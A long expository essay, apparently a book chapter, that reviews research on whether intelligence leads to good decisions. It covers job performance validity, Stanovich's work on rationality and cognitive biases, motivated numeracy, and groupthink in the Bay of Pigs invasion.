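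In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues compared Hunter's value of *U* with later studies from the same testing programme, which covered about 38,000 people. Using Hunter's method with a small adjustment, they found that applicants' scores varied only 6% more than employees'. Other researchers re-examined the original reports, and their results implied a difference of about 16%. The formula raises 0.36 to 0.38 with the first figure and to 0.41 with the second. The critics may be right that the older studies need some correction, but these figures support a much smaller one than Hunter's.

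The critics have a better argument about how to measure performance. Cucina and Hayes report in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that tests of quantitative reasoning had a corrected correlation of 0.31 with supervisors' ratings but 0.62 with performance in work simulations. In a large US Army project, general ability had a correlation of 0.65 with a measure of soldiering skill that included written and hands-on tests, but only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance.

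Simulations and ratings measure different things, and the corrected correlation between them is only about 0.35. A simulation measures whether an employee can do a task when asked, while a rating also depends on whether she does it day to day, notices that a colleague needs help, and gets on with her boss. Some of these influences are bias, and some are part of doing the job well. The good-use claim is about what people do with their ability, so the lower correlations between intelligence scores and ratings count somewhat against it, even if simulations are the better measure of skill.

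The decline in recent studies may also have happened without ability becoming less useful. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education and to employers who demand degrees. If universities have already done much of the sorting by ability, applicants' test scores will differ less. The correlation would then be low among applicants even if ability still mattered a great deal in the population as a whole.

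The disagreement continues, and in 2025 six critics, including Cucina, Hayes and Oh, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. But both sides think more able people do better at work on average.

### School, health and money

Intelligence predicts success at school better than success at work. Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) combined studies of about 105,000 pupils and estimated a corrected correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades. Some of this correlation may arise because schooling raises intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by one to five points.

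More intelligent children also tend to live longer. Catherine Calvin and colleagues (2011) reviewed sixteen studies covering more than a million people who had taken an intelligence test in childhood or early adulthood. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 24% less likely to die during the follow-up, which lasted between 17 and 69 years. Childhood social class explained very little of this difference.

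Longevity is useful evidence because nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and the effects of smoking or ignoring a doctor's advice may take decades to appear. Intelligent people may live longer partly because they make better decisions about their health. But they may also have better-paid and safer jobs, or a healthy body may help both the brain and the heart work well. We can't separate these causes using death rates alone.

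Sumit Agarwal and Bhashkar Mazumder (2013) found some support for the idea that clever people make fewer mistakes with money. They studied people who had moved a debt to a new credit card with a low introductory rate. The low rate applied only to the old debt, and new purchases were charged a much higher rate, so it was cheaper to make them on another card. People with higher scores on a US military test, especially in mathematics, were much less likely to make the mistake of using the new card for purchases.

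The evidence that high scores predict wealth is weaker. Jay Zagorsky (2007) studied about 7,400 Americans and found that people with higher scores earned more. After accounting for other differences between them, however, he found no clear relation between scores and wealth.

### Do the benefits level off at the top?

In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs of at least 135. About two-thirds of them graduated from college, at a time when fewer than one American in ten did. Many became scientists, lawyers or doctors, but none won a Nobel Prize. Terman's team had also tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley as boys, who scored too low to take part and each later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

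Nobel Prizes are so rare that a group of 1,500 will probably contain no winners even if intelligence greatly improves the odds. This story is therefore weak evidence that very high intelligence doesn't matter, though people often use it to argue that. A more informative test is Terman and his colleague Melita Oden's comparison of the most and least successful men in the group. They found little difference in childhood IQ, but the successful men were more persistent and confident.

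Range restriction could explain this result too. If IQ is normally distributed, scores above 135 have a standard deviation of less than five points. A correlation of 0.51 in the whole population would shrink to about 0.18 among people in that range. The two groups of men could therefore have had similar IQs even if additional intelligence kept helping at the same rate.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started in 1971, gave children of about twelve the SAT, a college entrance exam usually taken at seventeen or eighteen. Children who had all reached the top of an ordinary test got very different scores on the SAT. Decades later, among the ablest 1%, those in the top quarter had more doctorates, patents and scientific publications than those in the bottom quarter. Harrison Kell and colleagues (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in the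 top one in 10,000, and 44% had a doctorate by age 38.

So the benefits of ability continue well above the level at which an ordinary test stops distinguishing people, at least for this kind of achievement. Matt Brown and colleagues (2021) also found no point beyond which higher scores stop helping, using data on 48,558 people in Britain and the United States. In Sweden, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) found that the average ability of 59,000 men rose with their wages only up to about €60,000 a year. But they grouped the men by wage rather than by ability, so additional ability could still help each man even if the highest salaries depended mainly on family connections and luck.

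Kell and his colleagues emphasise that many people in their sample were responsible for critical decisions in business, medicine and law. This shows that employers trusted them, but the researchers did not assess whether the decisions were good.

### Presidents

In *Presidential IQ, Openness, Intellectual Brilliance, and Leadership* (2006), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton estimated IQs for 42 US presidents to study how intelligence relates to performance in high office. Catharine Cox had estimated the IQs of eight of them in 1926, from accounts of what they achieved when young. Simonton also had scores for the "intellectual brilliance" of 39 presidents, based on descriptions of their personalities, and expert ratings of how open 32 of them were to new ideas and experiences. He used the relations between these measures to estimate the missing IQs.

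Among the presidents, John Quincy Adams had the highest estimated intelligence and Ulysses Grant the lowest. Presidents with higher estimates also tended to get higher ratings for their performance in office. If the estimates are right, this supports the good-use claim for people whose decisions have some of the largest consequences.

But for 34 of the 42 presidents, the estimated IQ comes entirely from judgements of personality. The biographers and experts who made these judgements usually knew how the presidency had turned out, and it is easy to remember a successful president as brilliant. In the study of intellectual brilliance, Simonton removed identifying details from the descriptions before his raters read them. This kept the raters' opinions of the presidents out of the scores, but not the biographers' opinions.

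Performance ratings are also a poor measure of the quality of decisions. In Simonton's earlier work, a president's reputation for greatness rose with his years in office and his years leading the country in war, and was higher if he was assassinated. Being assassinated isn't evidence of good decisions. War does require important decisions, but because years of war raise a president's reputation, one who avoided a war through skilful diplomacy might get less credit than one who blundered into it and won.

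### Managers and the people they manage

*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) compared managers' intelligence test scores with other people's ratings of how they led. According to EHS Today, the study covered 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies. The ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for personality, age, sex, company and country.

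Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in the 1980s. A leader who is somewhat cleverer than the group can solve its problems and explain the solutions, but one who is much cleverer may propose solutions that the others can't follow, and may seem remote to them. If this is right, the best IQ for a leader depends on the group, so researchers in a laboratory could understand a leader who would confuse a sales team.

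Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, reports that the ratings came from peers and subordinates. The raters described behaviour, such as whether a manager inspired people or helped them reach their targets. This behaviour is part of leadership, but people can judge it without knowing whether the manager's decisions were sound. Suppose a manager closes a product line that would otherwise fail in three years. Her staff see colleagues lose their jobs but never see the losses she prevented, so they may rate her below a more charming manager who keeps the product going. Staff may also rate a manager too highly, because a confident explanation can make a bad decision look wise.

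Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have fewer difficulties in strategic roles, according to the University of Lausanne, because people will judge them mainly by whether they meet their targets. Scientific American's *Why People Dislike Really Smart Leaders* says earlier research had found that groups with smarter leaders got better objective results. In a large meta-analysis, Timothy Judge and colleagues (2004) estimated a corrected correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, about equally strong whether leadership was measured objectively or by people's impressions. The correlation was weaker when leaders were under stress, which is a problem for the good-use claim because important decisions are often stressful.

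The fall in ratings above 120 is therefore weak evidence that very intelligent managers make bad decisions, though it may still affect who gets to make them. If companies base promotions partly on such ratings, they may pass over some people who would have done well in senior jobs.

### When nobody can mark the decision

Ability probably improves performance mainly by helping people learn. Schmidt and Hunter call ability the best available predictor of how much people learn in training and on the job, and Cucina and Hayes cite Hunter's finding that job knowledge was the best predictor of performance. An able new courier, for example, learns the one-way streets sooner because he remembers his wrong turns.

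A minister who reforms the pension system may do it only once, and she may not live to find out whether it worked. She can't learn from her mistakes as someone who repeats a task can. Her intelligence can still help her understand what happened in other countries and check the actuaries' calculations. But the correlations between intelligence scores and job performance come mostly from work that people do repeatedly under a supervisor, and we don't know how much a high score helps with a decision like hers.

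These studies measure performance against a set standard. Examiners decide what counts as a good essay, employers decide what counts as good work, and forecasts are checked against what happened. Other decisions require a choice between goals, and people can disagree about which matters more. Suppose a hospital director must decide whether to close a small maternity ward. A larger hospital forty miles away would be slightly safer for difficult births, but the local women want to have their babies near their families. An able director will probably estimate the risks and travel times better, and the evidence about work gives us some reason to prefer her for that part of the job. None of these studies tested whether she would also be better at deciding how much extra risk is worth accepting so that a woman can give birth near her mother.

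## Do more intelligent people reason with less bias?

The hospital director must estimate a risk before she can weigh it against the wishes of local families, and a bias may distort her estimate. A bias is a tendency to err in one direction. She might overrate the danger because she remembers one terrible birth, or underrate it because she wants to save the ward. If the good-use claim is true, more intelligent people should make fewer such errors.

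The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued since the early 1990s that more intelligent people often make just as many biased judgements as others. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) note that critics of IQ tests usually complain that the tests leave out empathy, motivation or social skill. Stanovich and West think this concedes too much, because it suggests that the tests cover thinking itself. They argue that the tests also leave out rationality, which is part of thinking.

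### Clever people with strange beliefs

In 1993 Stanovich introduced the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. The word resembles "dyslexia", which psychologists then commonly diagnosed when a child read much worse than they expected from her intelligence. One of Stanovich's examples was William Crookes, the chemist who discovered thallium. Spiritualist mediums repeatedly fooled Crookes, and he never stopped believing in them.

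Stanovich also cited a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs. Of those who answered, 44% believed in astrology and 51% in biorhythms, the theory that fixed cycles starting at birth govern a person's good and bad days. So a high IQ doesn't rule out such beliefs, but without the same figures for other Canadians, we can't tell whether it makes them less common.

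The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that nobody had conclusively disproved these beliefs, and worried that psychologists would call people dysrational simply for disagreeing with them. Stanovich replied that the term should apply to how people arrive at a belief, not what they believe. It is hard to study how somebody came to believe in astrology, so researchers mostly use short problems that have an agreed standard of good reasoning.

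### Stanovich's three-part model

In the best-known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver must find the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, but many people immediately think of 10 cents for the ball. At that price, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Shane Frederick published this problem in 2005 as one of the three questions in his cognitive reflection test. Another is about a patch of lily pads that doubles every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It takes 47 days to cover half the lake, but many people answer 24. Only 17% of the roughly 3,400 people Frederick tested got all three questions right, and even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fewer than half the students did.

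Almost all these students could have checked that 10 cents and $1.10 don't add up to $1.10. Stanovich explains their mistake by dividing the mind into three parts:

- The autonomous mind consists of fast, automatic processes that produce an answer without effort, such as "10 cents".
- The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back an automatic answer and work out another one step by step.
- The reflective mind is a person's disposition to use that capacity, for instance by checking an answer that came easily.

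Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe the automatic answer as a default that people keep unless they reflect and override it. In this model, intelligence tests mainly measure the algorithmic mind. People taking the tests are told to do their best, and few of the questions have a tempting wrong answer, so a person's score doesn't depend much on whether she usually checks her first thought unprompted. Two people could therefore have equal scores and differ greatly in how often they use their ability.

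Knowledge matters as well. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects one person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a person picked at random tests positive, how likely is she to be infected? The most common answer is 95%. But out of 1,000 people, one will be infected and about 50 of the other 999 will test positive by mistake, so the probability is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Someone who has never learnt to take account of how rare a disease is may get this wrong even after thinking about it for a long time.

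### What does the cognitive reflection test measure?

If the three-part model is right, a test with tempting wrong answers should predict other reasoning errors better than an intelligence test alone. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011), found that the reflection test helped to predict performance on other bias problems even after they controlled for intelligence and for executive functions, such as the ability to hold back a response. They suggested that the test captures how readily people settle for the first answer, because it measures their behaviour rather than their descriptions of themselves.

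But the three questions also require arithmetic. Someone who is bad at arithmetic may distrust "10 cents" and still fail to find the right answer. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, therefore devised questions that depend less on numbers. In one, you overtake the person in second place in a race and have to say what place you are now in. Many people say first, but the answer is second. The new questions seemed to measure much the same thing as the old ones while relying less on numerical skill, which is some evidence that the original test is not only about arithmetic.

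A correct answer also doesn't show that the person resisted a wrong one. When Barnabas Szaszi and colleagues (2017) asked people to think aloud, many of those who answered correctly were reasoning correctly from the start. Other participants reflected on their first answer and still got it wrong. Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that people with higher intelligence scores more often solved reasoning problems correctly by intuition. Practice may have made good reasoning automatic for them, as it does for a cashier who sees at once that the change is wrong.

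Nikki Blacksmith and colleagues (2019) analysed the pattern of answers to the reflection test and concluded that it probably measures cognitive ability. If so, the test's success in predicting other errors would be less of a problem for the good-use claim, because the test would be measuring one more kind of ability that reduces bias. Current evidence suggests that it measures a mixture of numerical skill, general ability and willingness to check, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much of good reasoning comes from disposition.

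### Which biases are unrelated to ability?

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, examined many biases in a series of experiments. The table shows some of the biases that were unrelated to cognitive ability and the four that were related.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Smaller among abler students? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Give an estimate close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one | No |
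| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcome is described in another way | No |
| Sunk cost | Continue with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
| Conjunction effect | Rate a detailed description as more probable than one part of it | No |
| Denominator neglect | Prefer 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 | Yes |
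| Probability matching | Sometimes bet on the less likely colour | Yes |
| Belief bias | Call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion | Yes |
| Matching bias | Test a rule by checking the cards it mentions | Yes |

Probability matching shows how ability can help. Suppose a die has four green faces and two red ones, and you win whenever you guess the colour correctly. If you always say green, you will be right 67% of the time. If you match the probabilities by saying green on two-thirds of the throws, you will be right only 56% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓). The question contains all the information you need, so someone who can do the calculation has a good reason to switch to always saying green.

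The researchers tested the biases unrelated to ability differently, usually by giving each student only one version of a problem and comparing the answers of different groups (a between-subjects design). In tests of the conjunction effect, for example, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist. One group estimates how likely she is to be a bank teller, and another estimates how likely she is to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second estimate should be lower, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but it tends to be higher. Nobody can see the contradiction, since each person has rated only one description.

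A student who sees both descriptions can notice that they conflict. In earlier research by Stanovich and West, more able students were somewhat more consistent when they saw both versions of framing and conjunction problems. This fits the three-part model, in which ability helps people correct an automatic answer once something alerts them to it, but doesn't make them much more likely to notice on their own that it needs correcting.

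This matters for decisions outside the laboratory because people usually see only one version of a problem. A patient may hear that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that one patient in ten dies, but rarely hears both. However, the experiments mostly involved university students, so range restriction probably lowered the correlations, as it did for the couriers. Comparing the size of a bias in two halves of a student sample can also miss small differences. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from ability among students than against a small benefit in the whole population.

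### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support what one already believes. In the 1980s David Perkins asked people to discuss an issue and found that more intelligent people produced more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they produced against their own position. Later researchers found the same pattern with other tasks.

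Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise badly designed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which contradicted them. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds of experiment. But everybody tended to be harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, and this difference was no smaller among people with higher verbal ability.

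In other studies, Stanovich and West asked students about matters that affected them. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers were less willing to accept the risks of alcohol. The researchers found this kind of bias on fifteen issues, and it was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

The researchers also told American students about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. One group read that the car was German and that the United States might ban it. The other read that it was a Ford Explorer, an American car, and that Germany might ban it. Both groups read the same statistic, which was true of the Explorer.

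| | Dangerous German car in the United States | Dangerous American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The country should ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| It should not be allowed on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Students of above-average ability showed as large a difference as the other students. Myside bias may not explain all of the difference, because an American might reasonably hesitate more to tell Germany what to ban than to give an opinion about American law. The researchers could have tested this by also asking about a Japanese car in Germany.

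The instructions seem to make a difference here too. Belief bias is closely related to myside bias, but it declines with ability. In a typical problem, students read that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does follow, although the first statement is absurd. The instructions tell students to assume that the statements are true, and the abler ones are better at doing so. In the myside experiments, nobody told participants to set their opinions aside.

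Myside bias may also be unrelated to intelligence because it isn't a stable trait. When Maggie Toplak and Stanovich (2003) asked students to argue about several issues, those who were one-sided about one issue, such as tuition fees, were not especially one-sided about others, such as selling organs. If the amount of bias depends mainly on how strongly someone feels about the issue, no general ability could correlate strongly with it. This explanation fits less well with Stanovich's idea of rationality as a trait, but it still counts against the good-use claim, because intelligent people, like everyone else, would have strong feelings about some issues.

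### Is rationality mostly intelligence after all?

In their 2014 article, Stanovich and West said they were building a test that would measure rational thinking as IQ tests measure intelligence. Stanovich, West and Toplak published the test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, in *The Rationality Quotient* (2016). Its twenty subtests cover areas such as probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and financial knowledge. Total scores correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short test of cognitive ability that included antonyms, analogies and a word checklist.

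This correlation is perhaps the most serious problem for Stanovich's case. Two ordinary intelligence tests often correlate only a little above 0.7, and the short intelligence test used here covered only verbal ability. Correcting for measurement error, as in the job performance studies, would raise the correlation from 0.695 to about 0.82 if each test had a reliability of 0.85. Stuart Ritchie, reviewing the book in 2017, doubted that Stanovich's test measured something distinct from intelligence, given such a high correlation.

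It may seem odd that the total has such a high correlation with ability when Stanovich and West put the correlations for individual reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. But chance errors and peculiarities of single tasks tend to cancel out in a total. Suppose there are twenty subtests, equally variable, and each has a correlation of 0.30 with ability and 0.15 with each of the others. The correlation between their total and ability is

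20 × 0.30 ÷ √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) = 6 ÷ 8.77 = 0.68

Low correlations between intelligence and performance on individual tasks are therefore compatible with a close relation between intelligence and rationality in general. Similarly, IQ could correlate weakly with answers to a single exam question but strongly with scores on the whole exam.

The size of the correlation determines how common dysrationalia could be. If both traits follow a bell-shaped curve, we can calculate how many people with an IQ of 130 would be less rational than the average person:

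| Correlation between intelligence and rationality | People with an IQ of 130 who are below average in rationality |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 26% |
| 0.54 | 10% |
| 0.695 | 3% |

At 0.30, dysrationalia would be an everyday matter among clever people. At 0.695, it would be unusual.

The middle figure comes from *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* by Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021). They gave 331 young adults from Atlanta, about half of whom had been to college, ten tests of mental ability and four of rationality. They correlated what the tests of each kind had in common, rather than the raw scores, which largely removes measurement error. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54, and a model in which the two were identical fitted the results much worse.

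The rationality tests still correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues take this as evidence that these tests measure something that other ability tests miss. But vocabulary and reading tests also still correlate after the same adjustment, because they share verbal ability. Rationality could be another broad ability below *g* in the hierarchy. The researchers acknowledge that the tests may also correlate because they use similar word problems.

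They also found that the rationality tests weren't very closely related to one another. Their rationality factor accounted for 74% of the differences in scores on problems like the one about Linda, but only 11% of those on a card task in which people have to look for evidence against a rule. The factor mostly reflected skill with probability. So we can learn from the study how closely intelligence is related to probabilistic reasoning, but much less about the rest of rationality.

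The ability to control attention correlated at 0.49 with rationality and explained part of the connection between rationality and intelligence. This is plausible, since a person who can resist distraction on an attention test may also find it easier to resist the automatic answer "10 cents". But the researchers note that being able to override an automatic answer differs from being inclined to do so. They didn't measure inclination, so they couldn't tell how much it mattered.

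The high correlation for the full test and the absence of a correlation for several biases can both be right. To score a person for framing, a tester has to show them both versions of a problem, perhaps some time apart, and see whether they answer consistently. The between-subjects experiments measure a bias only in groups. A test of individuals will therefore tend to favour problems in which a person can recognise a mistake, and ability helps most on these problems. The objection succeeds against the claim that intelligence and rationality are generally unrelated, but it doesn't show that intelligent people are protected against biases they have no opportunity to notice.

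### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described several well-known biases to students and asked how likely they and other students were to show each one. If a student gives herself a 3 for anchoring and other students a 4, she has a blind spot of one point for that bias.

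More intelligent students didn't have smaller blind spots; if anything, theirs were slightly larger. When the researchers gave the students some of the bias problems, those without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Knowing that you are as fallible as everyone else apparently isn't enough to prevent the mistakes.

The New Yorker reported the study under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that this gets the study wrong. West and his colleagues said that most biases are less common among people with higher ability, and presented the blind spot as an exception.

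An able student who thinks she is less prone to certain biases than other students may be right. If ability does reduce denominator neglect, for example, she has some reason to think she is less prone to it. The slightly larger blind spots of able students are therefore only weak evidence that intelligence distorts self-knowledge. These blind spots would do more harm with framing or myside bias, where she may assume that her ability protects her although it probably doesn't.

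### Numbers and politics

Dan Kahan and colleagues designed an experiment to find out whether ability can make bias worse. They first circulated *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* in 2013. They gave about 1,100 Americans a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and asked about their politics. Some of the participants then saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

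| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved for 223 of the 298 people who used the cream (75%) and for 107 of the 128 who didn't (84%), so people who used the cream did worse. We have to compare proportions because more people used the cream than went without it. Someone who looks only at the counts may think the cream works, because 223 is much larger than 107 and also larger than 75, the number of cream users whose rash didn't improve. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings exchanged, so for them the correct answer was that the cream worked. More numerate people were more likely to get the answer right.

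The rest saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The columns showed the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. The correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall without a ban in one version and with a ban in the other. Liberals did better when the correct answer favoured the ban, and conservatives did better when it didn't.

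Kahan and his colleagues reported that this political difference was largest among the most numerate. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people with low numeracy, the gap was about 25 points.

They proposed that people use their ability selectively. Suppose a numerate conservative's first impression is that the ban reduced crime. She doesn't like this conclusion, so she works out the proportions in the table and finds that the impression was wrong. A numerate liberal is happy with the same first impression and stops there. Another conservative may dislike the conclusion just as much but not know how to calculate the proportions. On this account, numeracy increases the disagreement because it helps people find the correct answer mainly when they want to find it, not because it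 makes the liberal worse at reading tables.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it was weaker than one might expect from the size of the sample. About half the participants saw the gun-control tables. Dividing the most numerate quarter of them by politics and by version of the table leaves only about 35 people in each of the four groups. Kahan and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the participants, which uses the data more efficiently, but the estimate for the most numerate still depended on relatively few people.

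Later researchers did not find the same pattern. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) published their analysis plan before repeating the experiment, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis for its interesting result. They did not confirm that political bias grows with numeracy. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population.

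These results make it unlikely that numeracy has an effect close to the one Kahan and his colleagues reported, although it may have a small effect or matter for some issues. They also give little support to the good-use claim, which would lead us to expect numerate people to be less politically biased than others. If there is no association, they are about equally biased.

### Where ability helps and where it doesn't

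Ability helps most when the problem contains the information needed to correct the mistake and people know to look for it. This is true of denominator neglect, probability matching and belief bias. Ability also helps with problems like the one about the virus, although this may be mainly because it makes the method easier to learn beforehand. People with higher scores also do better on the bat-and-ball problem, but many still get it wrong.

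When students saw only one version of a problem, ability made no detectable difference to anchoring, framing effects, sunk cost effects or outcome bias. This is less certain for people in general, because the samples included few people of low ability. The evidence is strongest for myside bias, since it comes from several research groups and very different tasks.

The evidence that ability makes bias worse is weak. More able students had only slightly larger blind spots, and later experiments did not confirm the effect of numeracy on political bias. But Burgoyne and colleagues found one task on which people with higher ability scores gave answers that were further from the correct ones on average. In one of the problems, 1% of people have skin cancer, and a test gives the wrong result 0.5% of the time. Someone who tests positive has about a 67% chance of having cancer.

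The scoring may explain this. Somebody who understands the accuracy of the test but forgets that the disease is rare will answer 99.5%, which is about 32 points too high. Somebody who has no idea and says 50% will be only 17 points too low. The more able people may therefore have understood more of the problem and still got a worse score. A doctor who made their mistake would be almost certain that a healthy patient had cancer, and could do more harm than a doctor who knew he was guessing.

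People making decisions about money, health and politics are rarely told to set their opinions aside. When Ruth looked at her friend's restaurant, nobody asked her to judge the sales figures as if they came from a stranger. If someone had, her mathematics would probably have helped her find the mistake, but without that instruction she could have used it to calculate how much money the restaurant would make her.

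## Why have groups of very able people made disastrous decisions?

Some groups of very able people have made famously bad decisions. Writers who doubt that intelligence brings good judgement often cite the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, the escalation of the war in Vietnam, and the collapse of an investment fund in 1998. These failures are surprising because members of a group should catch some of each other's mistakes, and so make fewer than they would alone, unless they all share the same bias.

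### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had trained and armed them. Castro's forces defeated them within three days, killing more than 100 and capturing about 1,200. President Kennedy had discussed the plan for over two months with advisers who included the former Ford Motor Company president Robert McNamara, the former Harvard dean McGeorge Bundy and the historian Arthur Schlesinger.

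The plan depended on an uprising, because the exiles were too few to defeat Castro's army. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, assessed the plan in February in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*. They counted about 1,000 exiles then, against an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. They expected the landing to succeed at first, but thought the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless many Cubans rebelled or more troops arrived. They also warned that the exiles had not practised landing from the sea, and that their own information about the exiles' fighting ability was second- or third-hand.

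Even so, the Chiefs gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the general who led the assessment, later said he had meant about 30%. Someone who read only the phrase could easily have thought the odds were better than even.

The Chiefs were also assessing a different landing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the exiles were then supposed to land near the port of Trinidad, close to the Escambray mountains. If the invasion failed, they could join the guerrillas there. The A-Mark Foundation quotes a memo of a meeting on 7 February at which officials asked whether the exiles could reach the mountains from the beach. Kennedy then asked for a less conspicuous landing, and the CIA chose the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles from the mountains across swamp and jungle. Schlesinger later admitted that the advisers hadn't fully realised this, though a map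 would have shown them.

The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, put most of the blame for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion on the agency (National Security Archive, 2026). He found that Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, had expected the landing to set off an uprising, although the CIA had no evidence that large numbers of Cubans could or would join in. He also concluded that CIA officials had misled the White House about the chances of success when they should have told Kennedy to stop.

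Colonel Jack Hawkins, who planned the military side, blamed Kennedy for cancelling air strikes on the day of the landing. The strikes might have helped the exiles hold out longer. But the Chiefs had already assumed successful air strikes in their assessment, and they still thought the exiles would eventually lose without an uprising or reinforcements.

### Groupthink

Kennedy's advisers could have discovered most of these weaknesses, and some had doubts. McNamara asked in January whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The psychologist Irving Janis, in *Groupthink*, tried to explain why such doubts had so little effect. He ruled out stupidity, because he thought the advisers were among the most talented people ever to serve an American government.

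Janis defined groupthink as a way of thinking in which members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. He thought members who value the group come to believe in its plans, play down their doubts even to themselves, and take other people's silence for agreement. He didn't think they went along mainly because they feared punishment for disagreeing.

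Much of his evidence concerns Schlesinger, who wrote a memorandum to Kennedy opposing the invasion but asked only a few timid questions at the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him to stop pushing his objections. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, failed to pass on the strong objections of three other officials. Whenever an adviser expressed a doubt, President Kennedy let the CIA answer it immediately instead of asking whether anyone else shared it. He also asked the advisers to vote on the plan one by one, but did not call on Schlesinger.

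A calculation shows how a group can lose the benefit of its members' ability when they don't speak up. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw and each of ten advisers has a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will notice is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. But if an adviser who notices the flaw has only a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that the group will hear about it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. Replacing the advisers with people twice as likely to notice the flaw would raise this to 46%. Getting the original advisers to speak up half the time they notice it would raise it to 80%.

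The psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the case in 1998, using memoirs and declassified documents that Janis had not seen. He concluded that the wish to keep the group united mattered less than Janis thought, and that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences. During his election campaign, Kennedy had accused the previous administration of being weak on Cuba. If he cancelled the invasion, more than a thousand angry exiles could tell people he had lost his nerve.

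Some of Janis's evidence fits Kramer's explanation just as well. Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind. An adviser who believes this may keep quiet because he thinks objecting is useless, even if he has no special attachment to the group.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, described the research on groupthink as a small but growing body of historical cases and laboratory tests. Experiments have not consistently confirmed Janis's main prediction, that closer groups make worse decisions. However, students who meet for an hour in a laboratory are a poor substitute for advisers who work together for years under a president they admire.

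The Bay of Pigs invasion failed mostly because of problems with information and incentives. The people who knew most about the plan wanted it to go ahead, and those with doubts had little to gain by voicing them. The CIA was overconfident about an uprising in Cuba, and Kennedy's advisers about keeping the American role secret. Cuban agents had reported on the CIA's training base in Guatemala four months before the invasion.

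Kennedy and his advisers paid less attention to whether they should overthrow Castro than to how to do it. Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy invited to one of the meetings, thought the United States could tolerate Castro and that invading Cuba would be wrong. When Fulbright finished, Kennedy went on to the next item without asking the others what they thought.

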